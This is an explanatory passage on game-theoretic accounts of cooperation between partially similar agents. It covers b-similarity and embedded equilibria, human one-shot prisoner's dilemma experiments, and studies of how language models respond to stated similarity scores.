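Suppose that all the players in a symmetric game use the same strategy s, and one of them considers switching to s′. In the theory of Kundu and colleagues, she expects each of the others to make the same switch with probability b and otherwise to stay with s. The shared strategy is a b-similarity equilibrium if no switch would raise her expected payoff. With two players, the condition is

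u(s, s) ≥ (1 − b)·u(s′, s) + b·u(s′, s′) for every strategy s′,

where u is a player's payoff when she uses the first strategy and the other uses the second. The probability b can also differ from one pair of players to another.

Only the first term on the right remains when b is 0, which gives Nash's test, and only the second remains when b is 1, which gives the diagonal test. In a symmetric game, a shared strategy gives every player the same payoff, so the best shared strategy for each player is also the best for the group.

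Kundu and colleagues compare a group of exact copies to one absent-minded agent who makes the same decision several times and never remembers having made it before. When she considers changing her choice, she can suppose that the change applies only on this occasion (b = 0) or every time (b = 1).

They know of no earlier work on this way of reasoning about similarity. For two players, though, the formula on the right is the one *Homo moralis* maximises, with b in place of the degree of morality κ, so the b-similarity equilibria of a two-player game are the symmetric Nash equilibria between two such moralists. As with δ, the difference is that b describes what a player expects, while κ describes what she values.

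In the twin dilemma with the standard payoffs, a player gets 1 − p + 2q. If both cooperate with probability x and she considers y instead, she expects the other to cooperate with probability (1 − b)x + by. Her payoff would then be

1 − y + 2[(1 − b)x + by] = 1 + 2(1 − b)x + (2b − 1)y.

Only the last term depends on her choice of y. If b is above 1/2, she wants y to be as high as possible, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. If b is below 1/2, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and at exactly 1/2 every shared strategy is one. The threshold falls as the benefit of cooperation grows. If cooperating still lowers a player's own payoff by 1 but raises the other's by 5 instead of 2, the threshold is 1/5.

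Like δ, b is not the probability that the two moves match. Suppose both players are defecting. If one keeps defecting, the other is certain to match her, and if she switches to cooperating, he matches her with probability b. The average of these two probabilities is (1 + b)/2. At the threshold, where b = 1/2, this average is 3/4, which is the matching probability at which evidential decision theory starts to recommend cooperation.

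This definition also avoids a problem with entangled equilibria, in which a player could expect the other player to respond in impossible ways. Under this definition, the other players either keep their strategy or switch to another one available to them. However, the concept applies only to symmetric games, and only to outcomes in which everyone starts from the same strategy.

### What likeness is worth in a large group

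An equilibrium with b slightly below 1 can be worse than the best shared strategy, but Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse. If every pair of players has the same b, no shared strategy can pay player i more than her equilibrium payoff by more than

Rᵢ(1 − bⁿ⁻¹),

where n is the number of players and Rᵢ is her payoff range, the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs she can get in the game.

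To prove this, suppose a player considers switching to the best shared strategy. All n − 1 others join her with probability bⁿ⁻¹, and she then gets the best shared payoff. If some of them don't join, she may do worse, but by no more than her payoff range. Since she is in equilibrium, her current payoff must be at least her expected payoff from switching.

As the number of players grows, the chance that all of them join becomes small, even if each one probably will. The table gives the largest possible shortfall as a share of the payoff range.

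| b | 2 players | 20 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 86% | nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 9.4% |

In Bob Wolf's button game, the shortfall can be as large as the bound allows. Suppose all twenty people are going to push the button for $100 each. A player who refrains gets $1,000 if all nineteen others refrain too and nothing otherwise, so she expects 1,000·b¹⁹ dollars. This is more than $100 only if b is above about 0.886. At that threshold b¹⁹ is 0.1 and the bound on the shortfall is $900, which is exactly how much less each player gets than if everyone had refrained.

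Other large groups do much better, because each additional cooperator helps. In a public goods game, every player can contribute one unit, and the players divide α times the total equally among themselves, with α between 1 and n. Full contribution is the only equilibrium if b is above

(n − α) / (α(n − 1)).

When α is 3/2, this threshold is 1/2 for three players and about 0.66 for a hundred, and it never exceeds 2/3. If b differs between pairs, full contribution is an equilibrium as long as each player's values of b for the others add up to at least n/α − 1. With three players and the same α, this minimum is 1, so a player who has a perfect copy in the group has just enough reason to keep contributing, even if the third player is a complete stranger to her.

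### Why almost perfect copies don't quite yield in Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can yield or go straight. In Kundu and colleagues' version, both get 0 if both yield. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both go straight, they crash and get −10 each. The best shared strategy is to yield for certain, so mutual yielding is the equilibrium for exact copies, but it is not an equilibrium for any b below 1.

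Suppose both are yielding and one driver considers going straight with a small probability ε. If the other doesn't join her, she gains ε on average, because she goes straight that often and never crashes. If he does join, each is as likely to be the lone driver who goes straight as the one who yields to him, so those payoffs cancel. They crash with probability ε², since they draw their moves independently, which costs her 10ε². Her expected gain is

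(1 − b)ε − 10bε².

The first term is larger than the second for any small enough ε, unless b is exactly 1. If b is 0.99, for example, any ε below about 0.001 produces a gain.

The failure is mild. In the only equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability (1 − b)/(10(1 + b)), which is 10% for strangers (b = 0), 3.3% at b = 0.5 and about 0.5% at b = 0.9. The probability falls steadily as b rises and reaches zero at b = 1, where both drivers always yield.

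The prisoner's dilemma is different because even a tiny shared move away from cooperation lowers each player's payoff in proportion to the size of the move. With the standard payoffs, if both players defect with probability ε, each loses ε. Kundu and colleagues prove a general version. If one shared strategy is better than all others, and every small shared departure from it lowers each player's payoff by at least some fixed multiple of its size, then that strategy is the only equilibrium whenever b is close enough to 1. This holds even if b differs between pairs.

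### Small changes and all changes

In these versions of Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, testing small changes gives the same answer as testing all of them. In the stag hunt it doesn't. Suppose both hunters get 5 if they hunt the stag together, a hunter who goes for a hare always gets 3, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Both are hunting hares, and one considers hunting the stag with probability y. She expects

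3 − 3y + 5by².

A small y lowers her expected payoff, because her loss from hunting fewer hares is proportional to y, while the two hunt the stag together only with probability by². If she switches completely (y = 1), she expects 5b, which is more than 3 when b is above 3/5. Kundu and colleagues' test therefore rules out mutual hare hunting when b is above 3/5. Garrabrant's test accepts it at every degree of entanglement, even for two perfect copies with δ = 1, who could each get 5 instead of 3 by hunting the stag.

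Testing all changes leaves some games with no equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues prove that a symmetric game with two players and two moves has a b-similarity equilibrium at every b, but with more moves it may not. They give the example of two sellers who each name a price of 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the prices are equal, each seller gets that price. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets that price minus 2.

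If both sellers charge the same price above 2, a seller who undercuts by 1 gains 1 if the other stays and loses 1 if he makes the same cut, which he does with probability b. She therefore wants to undercut when b is below 1/2. If both charge 2, a seller who raises her price to 5 expects to earn 5b instead of 2, so she wants to raise it when b is above 2/5. When b is between 2/5 and 1/2, no shared price is stable, and neither is any shared mixture of prices. When b is above 2/3, the only equilibrium is for both to charge 5.

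Their most extreme example has no equilibrium at any b strictly between 0 and 1. It is a form of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2, the loser gets −2 and a tie gives each player 1. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| **Paper** | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| **Scissors** | −2 | 2 | 1 |

When both players use the same strategy, each is as likely to win as to lose, so wins and losses cancel and the expected payoff is the probability of a tie. If they play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃, that probability is x₁² + x₂² + x₃². The expected payoff is 1 when the shared strategy is a single action, and reaches its minimum of 1/3 when all three actions are equally likely.

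No single action is an equilibrium when b is below 1. If both players are playing rock, a player who considers paper expects to win 2 with probability 1 − b and to tie for 1 with probability b. The expected payoff is 2 − b, which is more than the 1 each gets when both play rock. By the same reasoning, each player would switch from paper to scissors, and from scissors to rock.

No mixture is an equilibrium either. Suppose a player who mixes draws an action as usual, then considers switching to it for good. If the other player doesn't switch with her, her expected payoff, averaged over the draw, is unchanged. If he does, they are certain to tie, whereas before they might not have. On average, switching therefore gives her a higher payoff than continuing to mix, so switching to at least one of the actions in her mixture must be profitable. From the equal mixture, switching to any single action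 raises her expected payoff from 1/3 to 1/3 + 2b/3.

Yet the equal mixture is an entangled equilibrium. Suppose a player shifts her probabilities slightly in some direction and expects the other to shift his by δ times as much in the same direction. Her own shift makes no difference, because every action has an expected payoff of (1 + 2 − 2)/3 = 1/3 against the equal mixture. His shift alone makes no difference to her either, because her equal mixture also has an expected payoff of 1/3 against each of his actions. The rate of change of her expected payoff is therefore zero in every direction and for every value of δ, as Garrabrant's condition requires.

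She would in fact gain 2δε² in expectation by moving a probability of ε from scissors to rock, because ties become slightly more likely. Garrabrant's condition divides this gain by the size of the step before taking the limit. Since the gain is proportional to the square of the step, the limit is zero.

| Shared strategy | Payoff | Passes for small changes if | Passes for all changes if |
|---|---|---|---|
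| Any single action | 1 | δ is at least 1/3 | b = 1 |
| The equal mixture | 1/3 | always | b = 0 |

For exact copies, Garrabrant's test accepts every point on the diagonal where no small change in the shared strategy raises the payoff to first order. These points always include the best shared strategy, but they can also include the worst. Exact copies can avoid this problem by comparing all the shared strategies directly, but players who are only partly alike cannot. For them, the test of small changes may accept the worst outcome they could share, and under the test of all changes, each player may have a reason to abandon any strategy they share.

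### A description or a recommendation

Kundu and colleagues designed their concept to describe how language models reason when they learn how similar another player is to them. They doubt it can settle how an ideally rational agent should choose, because it seems to presuppose some evidential reasoning. A causal decision theorist who thinks the similarity is only a correlation will defect in the prisoner's dilemma at every value of b, even 1.

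Their definition also takes b as given, as Garrabrant's takes δ. A player could be told that she and another player are 80% alike, but the definition includes no way to determine whether that number is right. Meulemans and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google, have an answer.

### Agents that predict their own actions

In the standard model, a Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to possible environments and revises those probabilities as she observes more. The environments do not specify how she herself acts. Meulemans and colleagues instead describe "embedded" agents, who assign probabilities to possible universes. Each universe specifies how the agent acts and how everything else behaves, including other agents. She therefore predicts her own actions along with the rest of the world, and treats each action she takes as evidence about which universe she is in.

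The structure of one of their examples fits the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent thinks two universes are equally likely. She and the other player each cooperate with probability 0.9 in the first universe and 0.1 in the second. Within either universe, their moves are independent.

If she cooperates, the probability that she is in the first universe rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability that the other player cooperates is 0.9·0.9 + 0.1·0.1 = 0.82. If she defects, the same calculation gives 0.18. The degree of entanglement, δ, is the difference between the two, 0.64. With the standard payoffs, she expects 1.64 from cooperating and 1.36 from defecting. She doesn't have to assume a value for δ, because it follows from her uncertainty about which universe she and the other player share.

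Such beliefs are reasonable when agents have a common origin, for example when a company runs many copies of one AI model, or when they have arrived at similar solutions to similar problems. The mathematics also works when the link doesn't come from likeness. An agent who believed that others tend to do the opposite of what she does would get a negative δ.

An embedded agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff, predicting what follows each action by conditioning on it. This is evidential decision theory applied at every step. Meulemans and colleagues choose it partly because it makes new forms of cooperation possible and partly because current AI models also work by estimating conditional probabilities. In the causal alternative, which they also mention, the agent revises her beliefs only in response to what she observes, not to her own actions. In the example, such an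 agent would put the other's probability of cooperating at 0.5 whatever she did, and would defect. An agent's beliefs can therefore determine how large δ is, but she has a reason to act on it only if she takes the evidential view.

### The subjective and the common-knowledge equilibrium

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium, which differ in whose expectations count. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent has her own beliefs, and two conditions hold:

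1. Each agent's policy is a best response to her own beliefs, in the evidential sense just described.
2. Each agent's beliefs assign the correct probabilities to everything that actually happens when all the agents follow their policies.

The second condition doesn't constrain what she believes would follow from an action she never takes. Meulemans and colleagues use limits to define these beliefs, as Spohn did for his dependency equilibria. For example, an agent in the twin dilemma might believe that both players will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and that both will defect with probability ε. In the limit as ε goes to zero, she is sure that both will cooperate, and she still believes that if she defected, the other would too. Cooperating is then her best response, and since both do cooperate, she sees nothing that contradicts her beliefs.

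Mutual defection is also a subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent believes that the other would defect whatever she did. When each agent believes that her own action is no evidence about what the others will do, the agents play a Nash equilibrium, as in ordinary game theory.

In the common-knowledge version, which Meulemans and colleagues call simply an embedded equilibrium, agents can no longer hold different beliefs about actions that nobody takes. They all know one another's policies and which universes are possible, and they share a probability distribution q over those universes, which represents how the agents depend on one another. This distribution might come from nature, as with genetic kinship, or from a designer who made the agents alike. An agent uses the true probabilities for actions she sometimes takes and q for actions she never takes. The policies form an embedded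 equilibrium if each is a best response given these probabilities and the universe they produce is one the agents consider possible.

If the twins can only act alike under q, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium and mutual defection is not, as in the diagonal test. If they act independently under q, mutual defection is an embedded equilibrium and mutual cooperation is not. The theory takes q as given, so q plays much the same role as Garrabrant's δ. Only the subjective version derives the connection between the twins' actions from an agent's own beliefs.

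The switch between true probabilities and q can rule out the mixed strategy that is best for two copies. In the dilemma where a lone defector gets 5 and the other payoffs are standard, two copies do best if each cooperates with probability 3/4. Both moves then have positive probability, so the agents use the true probabilities for both. But each copy draws her move independently, so her move is no evidence about the other's, and she does better by defecting. This mixture, which Kundu and colleagues' test selects at b = 1, is therefore not an embedded equilibrium, even with a q that allows only matching moves. Two copies who follow the embedded theory cooperate for certain and get 2 each, while the mixture would give them an average of 2.125.

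### Learning and the grain of truth

Meulemans and colleagues also prove that embedded agents can reach a subjective equilibrium by learning. The result assumes that the agents play the same game repeatedly, know their own payoffs, see every past move and always play a best response to their current beliefs. For any margin of error ε > 0, there is then a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents' policies and beliefs form a subjective embedded equilibrium of the remaining game to within ε. The margin applies to the accuracy of their predictions, while their policies are exact best responses. If all the agents start with the same beliefs, their play also comes arbitrarily close to what an approximate embedded equilibrium would produce.

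The theorem has two conditions. One is that an agent's beliefs rule out no sequence of events entirely, so that she can always work out what an action would be evidence for. The other, which is much harder to meet, is the grain-of-truth condition. It requires a single constant C above zero such that, for every possible history,

(probability the agent assigns) ≥ C × (true probability).

An agent meets this condition if the real universe is on her list and she gives it any positive probability, even one in a million. An old theorem about Bayesian learning then implies that her predictions converge to the truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used the same condition in 1993 to show that ordinary Bayesian players learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium.

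The condition is hard to meet because the real universe contains the agents, whose behaviour depends on their beliefs. Suppose one agent's list leaves out the policy that the other is following. If she adds it, her beliefs change, and her own policy may change too. Her new policy may then be missing from the other agent's list, and if he adds it, his policy may change in turn. An adequate list therefore has to include the agents who reason with it.

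Meulemans and colleagues construct such lists, which include every universe that a computer could simulate. They give the agents an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer in general. The theorem therefore shows that consistent mutual prediction is possible in principle, but not how well a real program could approximate it.

The theorem is also less informative when agents have to learn their payoffs from experience and can't see everything the others do. An agent may then wrongly believe that any change to her policy would be disastrous, and never find out because she never changes it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this wider setting, any deterministic behaviour is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs.

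### Twins who don't know that they are twins

In their main example, two identical agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Neither knows at first that the other is a copy. Both care only about the current round's payoff, so they have no reason to cooperate for the sake of later rounds, and earlier rounds matter only as evidence.

Each agent starts with a probability a that the other is an exact copy. Otherwise, she thinks, he is a stranger whose policy comes at random from the same pool as her own. Because the agents really are identical, they make the same move in every round. Let m be the probability that a policy from the pool would have made the moves that she has made so far. If the other is a copy, the history required one policy to act this way, which has probability m. If he is a stranger, it required two separate policies to do so, which has probability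 m². By Bayes' rule, the probability that he is a copy is now

c = a / (a + (1 − a)m).

This probability is also her degree of entanglement δ, so she cooperates once c is above 1/2. In terms of her initial belief, the condition is

a > m / (1 + m).

Before the first round there is no history, so m is 1. She then cooperates immediately only if she thinks it more likely than not that she faces a copy. Suppose instead that a is 0.1 and that each of the first few rounds of defection halves m.

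| Round | Probability that the other is a copy | Both agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | defect |
| 2 | 0.18 | defect |
| 3 | 0.31 | defect |
| 4 | 0.47 | defect |
| 5 | 0.64 | cooperate |

After four rounds of mutual defection, the agents cooperate for ever, because further matching moves can only make it more likely that each is facing a copy. If they were reciprocating, mutual defection would give them no reason to start cooperating.

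But the agents may never reach cooperation, because some policies in the pool defect for as long as the other player does, and mutual defection gives no evidence against them. If such policies make up 30% of the pool, weighted by probability, m can never fall below 0.3, and the agents eventually cooperate only if a is above 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. If a is 0.2, the probability of a copy rises to about 0.45 and stays there, so the twins defect forever and never learn that they are copies.

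The outcome therefore depends on the initial probability a. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it should be high, because simpler hypotheses deserve more weight and a universe with two copies of one agent has a description about half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a reason to take the possibility of a copy seriously before there is any evidence for it, but a weaker one if an agent already knows something about where the others came from, since that knowledge should count for more than description length. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies the same account to agents built on large AI models, which have to infer from a partner's behaviour how similar it is to them.

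## How people and language models play against someone like themselves

The theories of partial likeness start from how alike two players are, or believe they are. Experiments can show how real players use such information. Psychologists have studied this in people, who only ever face someone roughly like themselves. Language models can face something much closer to a copy, and researchers have recently begun to test how that information affects their play.

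### People who don't know the other player's move

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky compared how people play a single round when they know the other player's move and when they don't. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), they report that many people defect after learning that the other has defected, and also after learning that the other has cooperated, but cooperate when they know neither. Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, give the rates:

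| What the player knows | Players who cooperate |
|---|---|
| The other defected | Almost none |
| The other cooperated | About 15% |
| Nothing about the other's move | 37% |

If people cooperated only because of what they guessed about the other player's move, those who were unsure would cooperate at a rate between the first two, so at most about 15% of the time. The actual rate is more than twice that. This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would make the same choice whether or not something is true should also make it without knowing. Binmore used the same reasoning when he argued that a rational player can choose her move without knowing the other player's.

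Evidential decision theory can allow this pattern, because a player's choice may be evidence about the other's move only until she learns what that move is. Shafir and Tversky argue instead that people who are uncertain often fail to think through each possibility. They also discuss "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence something they know it can't. They interpret choices in Newcomb's problem similarly.

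Kindness doesn't explain the pattern well. A player who wants to repay cooperation should cooperate most when she knows the other has cooperated. Daley and Sadowski also cite a 2012 experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues in which one person chose the payoffs for both players and the other had no move. People picked the selfish option more often in this version than in the ordinary game.

The result may depend on the setting, though. Shafir and Tversky's subjects played many different games, only a few of them prisoner's dilemmas. When Clark and Sefton (2001) had people play the dilemma repeatedly with one player moving first, they found some evidence of the opposite pattern. Daley and Sadowski suggest that uninterrupted repetition may make people think more about reciprocity.

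An experiment by Morris and colleagues (1998) helps separate evidential reasoning from a belief in influence. The two players moved one after the other, but the second did not learn what the first had done. People cooperated more when they moved first. Evidential decision theory does not explain this difference, because a similar person's choice is just as closely linked to one's own whether it comes before or after. The difference makes sense if people feel they can still influence a choice the other player has not yet made. Daley and Sadowski also mention that people bet more on a coin that is about to be tossed than on one that has landed with the result hidden. So at least some human cooperation may depend on an illusion of influence that evidential and causal theorists would both reject.

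#### Expecting others to choose as one does

People also tend to expect others to act as they do, a tendency psychologists call social projection. In several experiments since 1977, defectors have been more likely than cooperators to predict that their opponents would defect. This doesn't establish whether players decide what to do and then use that decision to predict their opponent's, or start with a view of other people and choose in light of it.

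A difference in expectations isn't enough to justify cooperating either. With the standard payoffs, a player would have to think the other player is at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate if she cooperates than if she defects. Comparing cooperators' predictions with defectors' doesn't measure this difference directly, because the predictions come from different people rather than from one person considering both of her possible moves.

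Daley and Sadowski build a model around such beliefs. Each player thinks that the other will match her move with probability α, whether she cooperates or defects, and will otherwise choose independently. With the standard payoffs, she cooperates if α is above one half, which makes α another version of the degree of entanglement δ. People differ in α, so some cooperate and others defect in the same game.

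The model can be applied to an experiment by Charness and colleagues (2016), who varied how tempting it was to defect. If the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection is 1, defecting in the mildest game gained a player 1/4 whatever the other player did, and 60% of players cooperated. In the harshest game, defecting gained 4 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and 23% cooperated. In the model, cooperating in the mildest game requires an α above 0.2. In the harshest game, it requires an α above about 0.63 if players correctly expect 77% of independent opponents to defect. The standard payoffs, where defecting always gains 1, fall between these two games.

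These numbers describe behaviour as if people held such beliefs. Other theories also predict less cooperation when the gain from defecting is larger, although Daley and Sadowski argue that models of altruism, fairness and reciprocity fit the wider evidence less well than their own. Their model assumes that magical thinking is a mistake, but they acknowledge that an evidential reasoner would behave the same way in these games.

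### Language models that know how similar the other player is

Current language models don't share the human tendency to cooperate in a single round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on several dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. All six defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned at length before answering.

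Kundu and colleagues gave nine models the same payoffs, but also told each one what percentage similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. They defined this as how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem, and added that the other agent had the same information. They used neutral labels for the two moves and instructed each model to maximise its own points. Each model replied with a probability for each move. The researchers varied the similarity from 0% to 100% in steps of ten and collected ten replies at every step.

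The first version of the instructions said only that "you are X% similar to your opponent". Models interpreted this in at least three ways: as a vague resemblance, as the chance that the two answers were correlated, or as the chance that both came from the same distribution. The final wording was meant to make clear that the similarity was in decision-making.

| Model | No mention of similarity | As the score rises from 0% to 100% |
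|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Defects | Switches sharply from defection to cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Defects | Moves to full cooperation over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Moves from full defection to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Peaks at 70% cooperation at a score of 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects | Always defects |
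| GPT-4o (2024) | Mixes the two moves | Still mixes, with slightly more cooperation |

The six models in the first three rows reach full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Each score has only ten replies, so the intermediate rates are rough, many with standard errors of around 15 percentage points. But the difference between models that end at full cooperation and one that never cooperates is far too large to be chance.

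#### Two meanings of the same percentage

Even with the final wording, a score such as 60% can mean two things. It could mean that the other agent will copy the model's choice with probability 0.6 and otherwise choose independently. The score is then the degree of entanglement δ, and cooperating is better above 50%. Or it could mean that the two moves will match with probability 0.6, in which case cooperating is better only above 75%. At 60%, cooperating is better under the first interpretation and defecting is better under the second.

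Both assumptions appear in the models' written reasoning. At a score of 40%, Qwen assumed that an agent who didn't copy it would defect, so it valued cooperating at 0.8 and defecting at 1. It calculated a threshold of 50% for cooperating and defected. At 80%, Claude Haiku valued cooperating at 1.6 and defecting at 1.4, which are the values if the other agent has an 80% chance of making the same choice and otherwise does the opposite. Kundu and colleagues found that models much more often assumed that an agent who didn't copy them would defect than that it would do the opposite.

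The standard payoffs can't clearly distinguish the two interpretations, because some models reach full cooperation below 75% and others above it. Changing the payoffs distinguishes them clearly. Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 and then to 10, and always gave a lone defector 1 more than that.

| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Threshold if the score is a chance of copying | Threshold if it is a chance of matching |
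|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% |

In the two games with higher payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost always once the score reached 10% to 30%. This fits the first interpretation and is far below the thresholds of the second. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10, which changes neither threshold, made no real difference. Gemini's behaviour came closer to the calculation when it reasoned for longer. It switched sharply at about 50% at the highest reasoning setting, and more gradually at low settings.

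These three models therefore behave much as b-similarity equilibrium predicts for players who may match each other's changes of strategy. They also did so when they had only a ranking of the outcomes, which isn't enough to calculate a threshold. In their written reasoning, they made up the missing payoffs, usually the standard ones.

#### Why some models defect against a perfect match

At a score of 100%, GPT 5.4 mini gave the textbook argument that defecting is better against either move, and concluded that both players will defect because they reason alike. It accepted that the two would make the same choice, but still used Nash's test to work out which one.

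Claude Haiku used the same argument in some of its replies at 80% and calculated expected payoffs in others. At 100% it argued that both players would recognise defection as dominant. This may explain why it cooperates less at higher match scores. A higher score makes the other player easier to predict, so a model that has already concluded that defection is rational will predict defection with more confidence. To use the symmetry argument, the model has to consider what the other player would do if the model itself had reached a different conclusion.

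Kundu and colleagues had another language model check all the replies for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was common at every score, while concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. Superrationality-style arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of replies. The models that cooperated therefore presented cooperation as a selfish choice, in line with the argument that cooperating with a copy can be in one's own interest.

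A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what determined its choice. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, cite research showing that models' explanations often don't match how they reached their decisions. The payoff experiments are better evidence of what determined the models' choices, because those choices changed roughly as the stated calculation implies.

### Effects of wording and of other games

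A player who follows such a calculation should treat "90% similar" and "10% different" as the same information. Gemini mostly did, and GPT 5.4 mini defected either way. When the instructions described differences instead of similarities, DeepSeek cooperated somewhat less, Gemma cooperated only at a difference of 0%, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether.

Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the instructions said that a similarity score existed but was currently unavailable. They defected when the instructions didn't mention similarity. Merely mentioning similarity seems to have prompted them to cooperate. Learning that a score exists is arguably slight evidence of a connection, but the score might have been zero.

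Adding a third player made cooperation much rarer. In a three-player public goods game that multiplies contributions by 1.5, Gemini still contributed at high rates when the similarity score was 60% or more, but the rates for DeepSeek and Gemma never exceeded 42%, and Claude Haiku contributed nothing. Kundu and colleagues point out that at a similarity of 50% to each of the others, the chance that both join in is only 25%. But that shouldn't raise the threshold above the 50% given by their own theory, because each contribution helps whether or not the third player makes one too. Most of these models therefore cooperated less than they should have under that theory. The low rates are especially hard to justify on evidential grounds at a score of 100%, where both others are certain to join.

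In the stag hunt, where hunting together is already a Nash equilibrium, the models usually chose the stag without any similarity score. Scores mattered mainly when they were low, which led the models to hunt hares instead. In Chicken, most models yielded about 90% of the time without a score, in line with the symmetric Nash equilibrium, and almost any score made them yield more. At a score of 0%, however, Gemma always went straight and Gemini yielded only 70% of the time. According to Kundu and colleagues, the reasoning was that a player can safely go straight against someone completely different, because the other player won't do the same. This assumes that a player with zero similarity does the opposite, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma, models more often assumed that an agent who didn't copy them would choose independently.

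### Scores that say nothing about the other player

In these experiments the researchers made up the score. To find out whether it mattered where the score came from, Kundu and colleagues told models that it came from a particular test both agents had taken. Seven of the tests were published sets of questions, including problems like Newcomb's, moral dilemmas, expert-level academic questions, and a survey of interests that asks, for example, how much one would like to drive a bus. Another was the prisoner's dilemma experiment itself.

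The models responded in nearly the same way whatever the similarity score was based on. Scores based on decision problems led to cooperation at slightly lower levels of similarity than most, but scores based on taste in jobs had almost as strong an effect. When the score came from a named test, Claude Haiku's cooperation no longer collapsed near 100% similarity, and it cooperated at high rates from about 60% upwards.

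In two control tests, the scores contained no information about either agent. An outside process tossed coins or rolled dice and assigned the results to the agents, regardless of what they said. A high score meant only that two random sequences happened to agree. The instructions explained this, yet Gemini and Claude Haiku responded to the scores. DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the sequences as irrelevant, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. People make similar mistakes. In a study by Burger and colleagues (2004), participants were more helpful to a stranger who supposedly shared their birthday.

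This is a serious problem for the view that the models were responding to evidence. An evidential theorist has no more reason than a causal theorist to cooperate because of matching coin tosses. A model may calculate correctly with a percentage without checking whether it measures how likely the two agents are to choose alike.

#### Real scores and their results

Kundu and colleagues then calculated real scores for five of the models, using 150 questions from each of four tests. The scores were high on the personality test, the moral dilemmas and the Newcomb-like problems. Across all four tests, every measurement fell between 62% and 99% except the rate of agreement on the academic questions, which were hard enough that the models gave very different answers.

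The models then played the prisoner's dilemma using these scores. Their average payoff can range from 1, if all defect, to 2, if all cooperate.

| Test behind the score | Score from agreement on answers | Score from a model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Academic questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

For the last column, each model read another's answers and explanations, without seeing its own answers, and judged how similar that model was to itself. On the academic questions, this raised the average payoff from a level reflecting almost full defection to one reflecting mostly cooperation, although the models' answers had not become any more alike. The models had judged themselves similar to agents whose answers often differed from theirs, and did so more readily when they could read the other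 agent's explanations.

Some models were also exploited, which the averages don't show directly. If GPT 5.4 mini always defected, as it did in the earlier experiments, and the other four always cooperated, the average would be 1.8. If the other four cooperated only with each other, the average would be at most 1.64. When scores came from agreement on answers, the averages for personality and moral dilemmas were above 1.64, so some models must have cooperated with GPT 5.4 mini and received nothing. Agreement about moral dilemmas is weak evidence about strategic choices, especially when some of the dilemmas have obvious answers, such as whether a surgeon should follow procedure or make a critical mistake.

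### Being the same model and making the same choice

A model's name is another possible signal of similarity. Long and Teplica had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each player received 10 points and could contribute any number of them. The game multiplied the total contribution by 1.6 and split it equally, so each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player. If both players contributed everything, each would earn 16 points per round, compared with 10 if neither contributed. Even a player who cared only about the current round would expect to gain by contributing if she thought the other was more than 25% likely to match any change in her contribution.

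GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3. In one condition, the instructions described each model's opponent as another AI agent. In the other, they falsely gave the model's own name as the opponent's. The table shows the change in points contributed per round from the first condition to the second.

| Model | First wording, both to serve the group | First wording, both to serve themselves | Second wording, both to serve the group | Second wording, both to serve themselves |
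|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

Under the first wording, models told to be selfish contributed more when they saw their own name, as an evidential reasoner might. But models told to serve the group contributed less, which is harder to explain. Most of the effect disappeared when Long and Teplica rephrased the instructions, stopped repeating the rules in every round and no longer asked for reasons. For two of the four models, the effect under selfish instructions reversed.

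The instructions named the opponent but didn't tell the model that it had the same name, so the model may not have understood, as the researchers intended, that it was playing against itself. In one reply, Claude Sonnet 4 took its own name to mean that it was facing another AI, which might have different strategic considerations. The repeated rounds also gave players ordinary reasons to reward and punish each other, so this experiment is weaker evidence about cooperation between copies than a single round would be.

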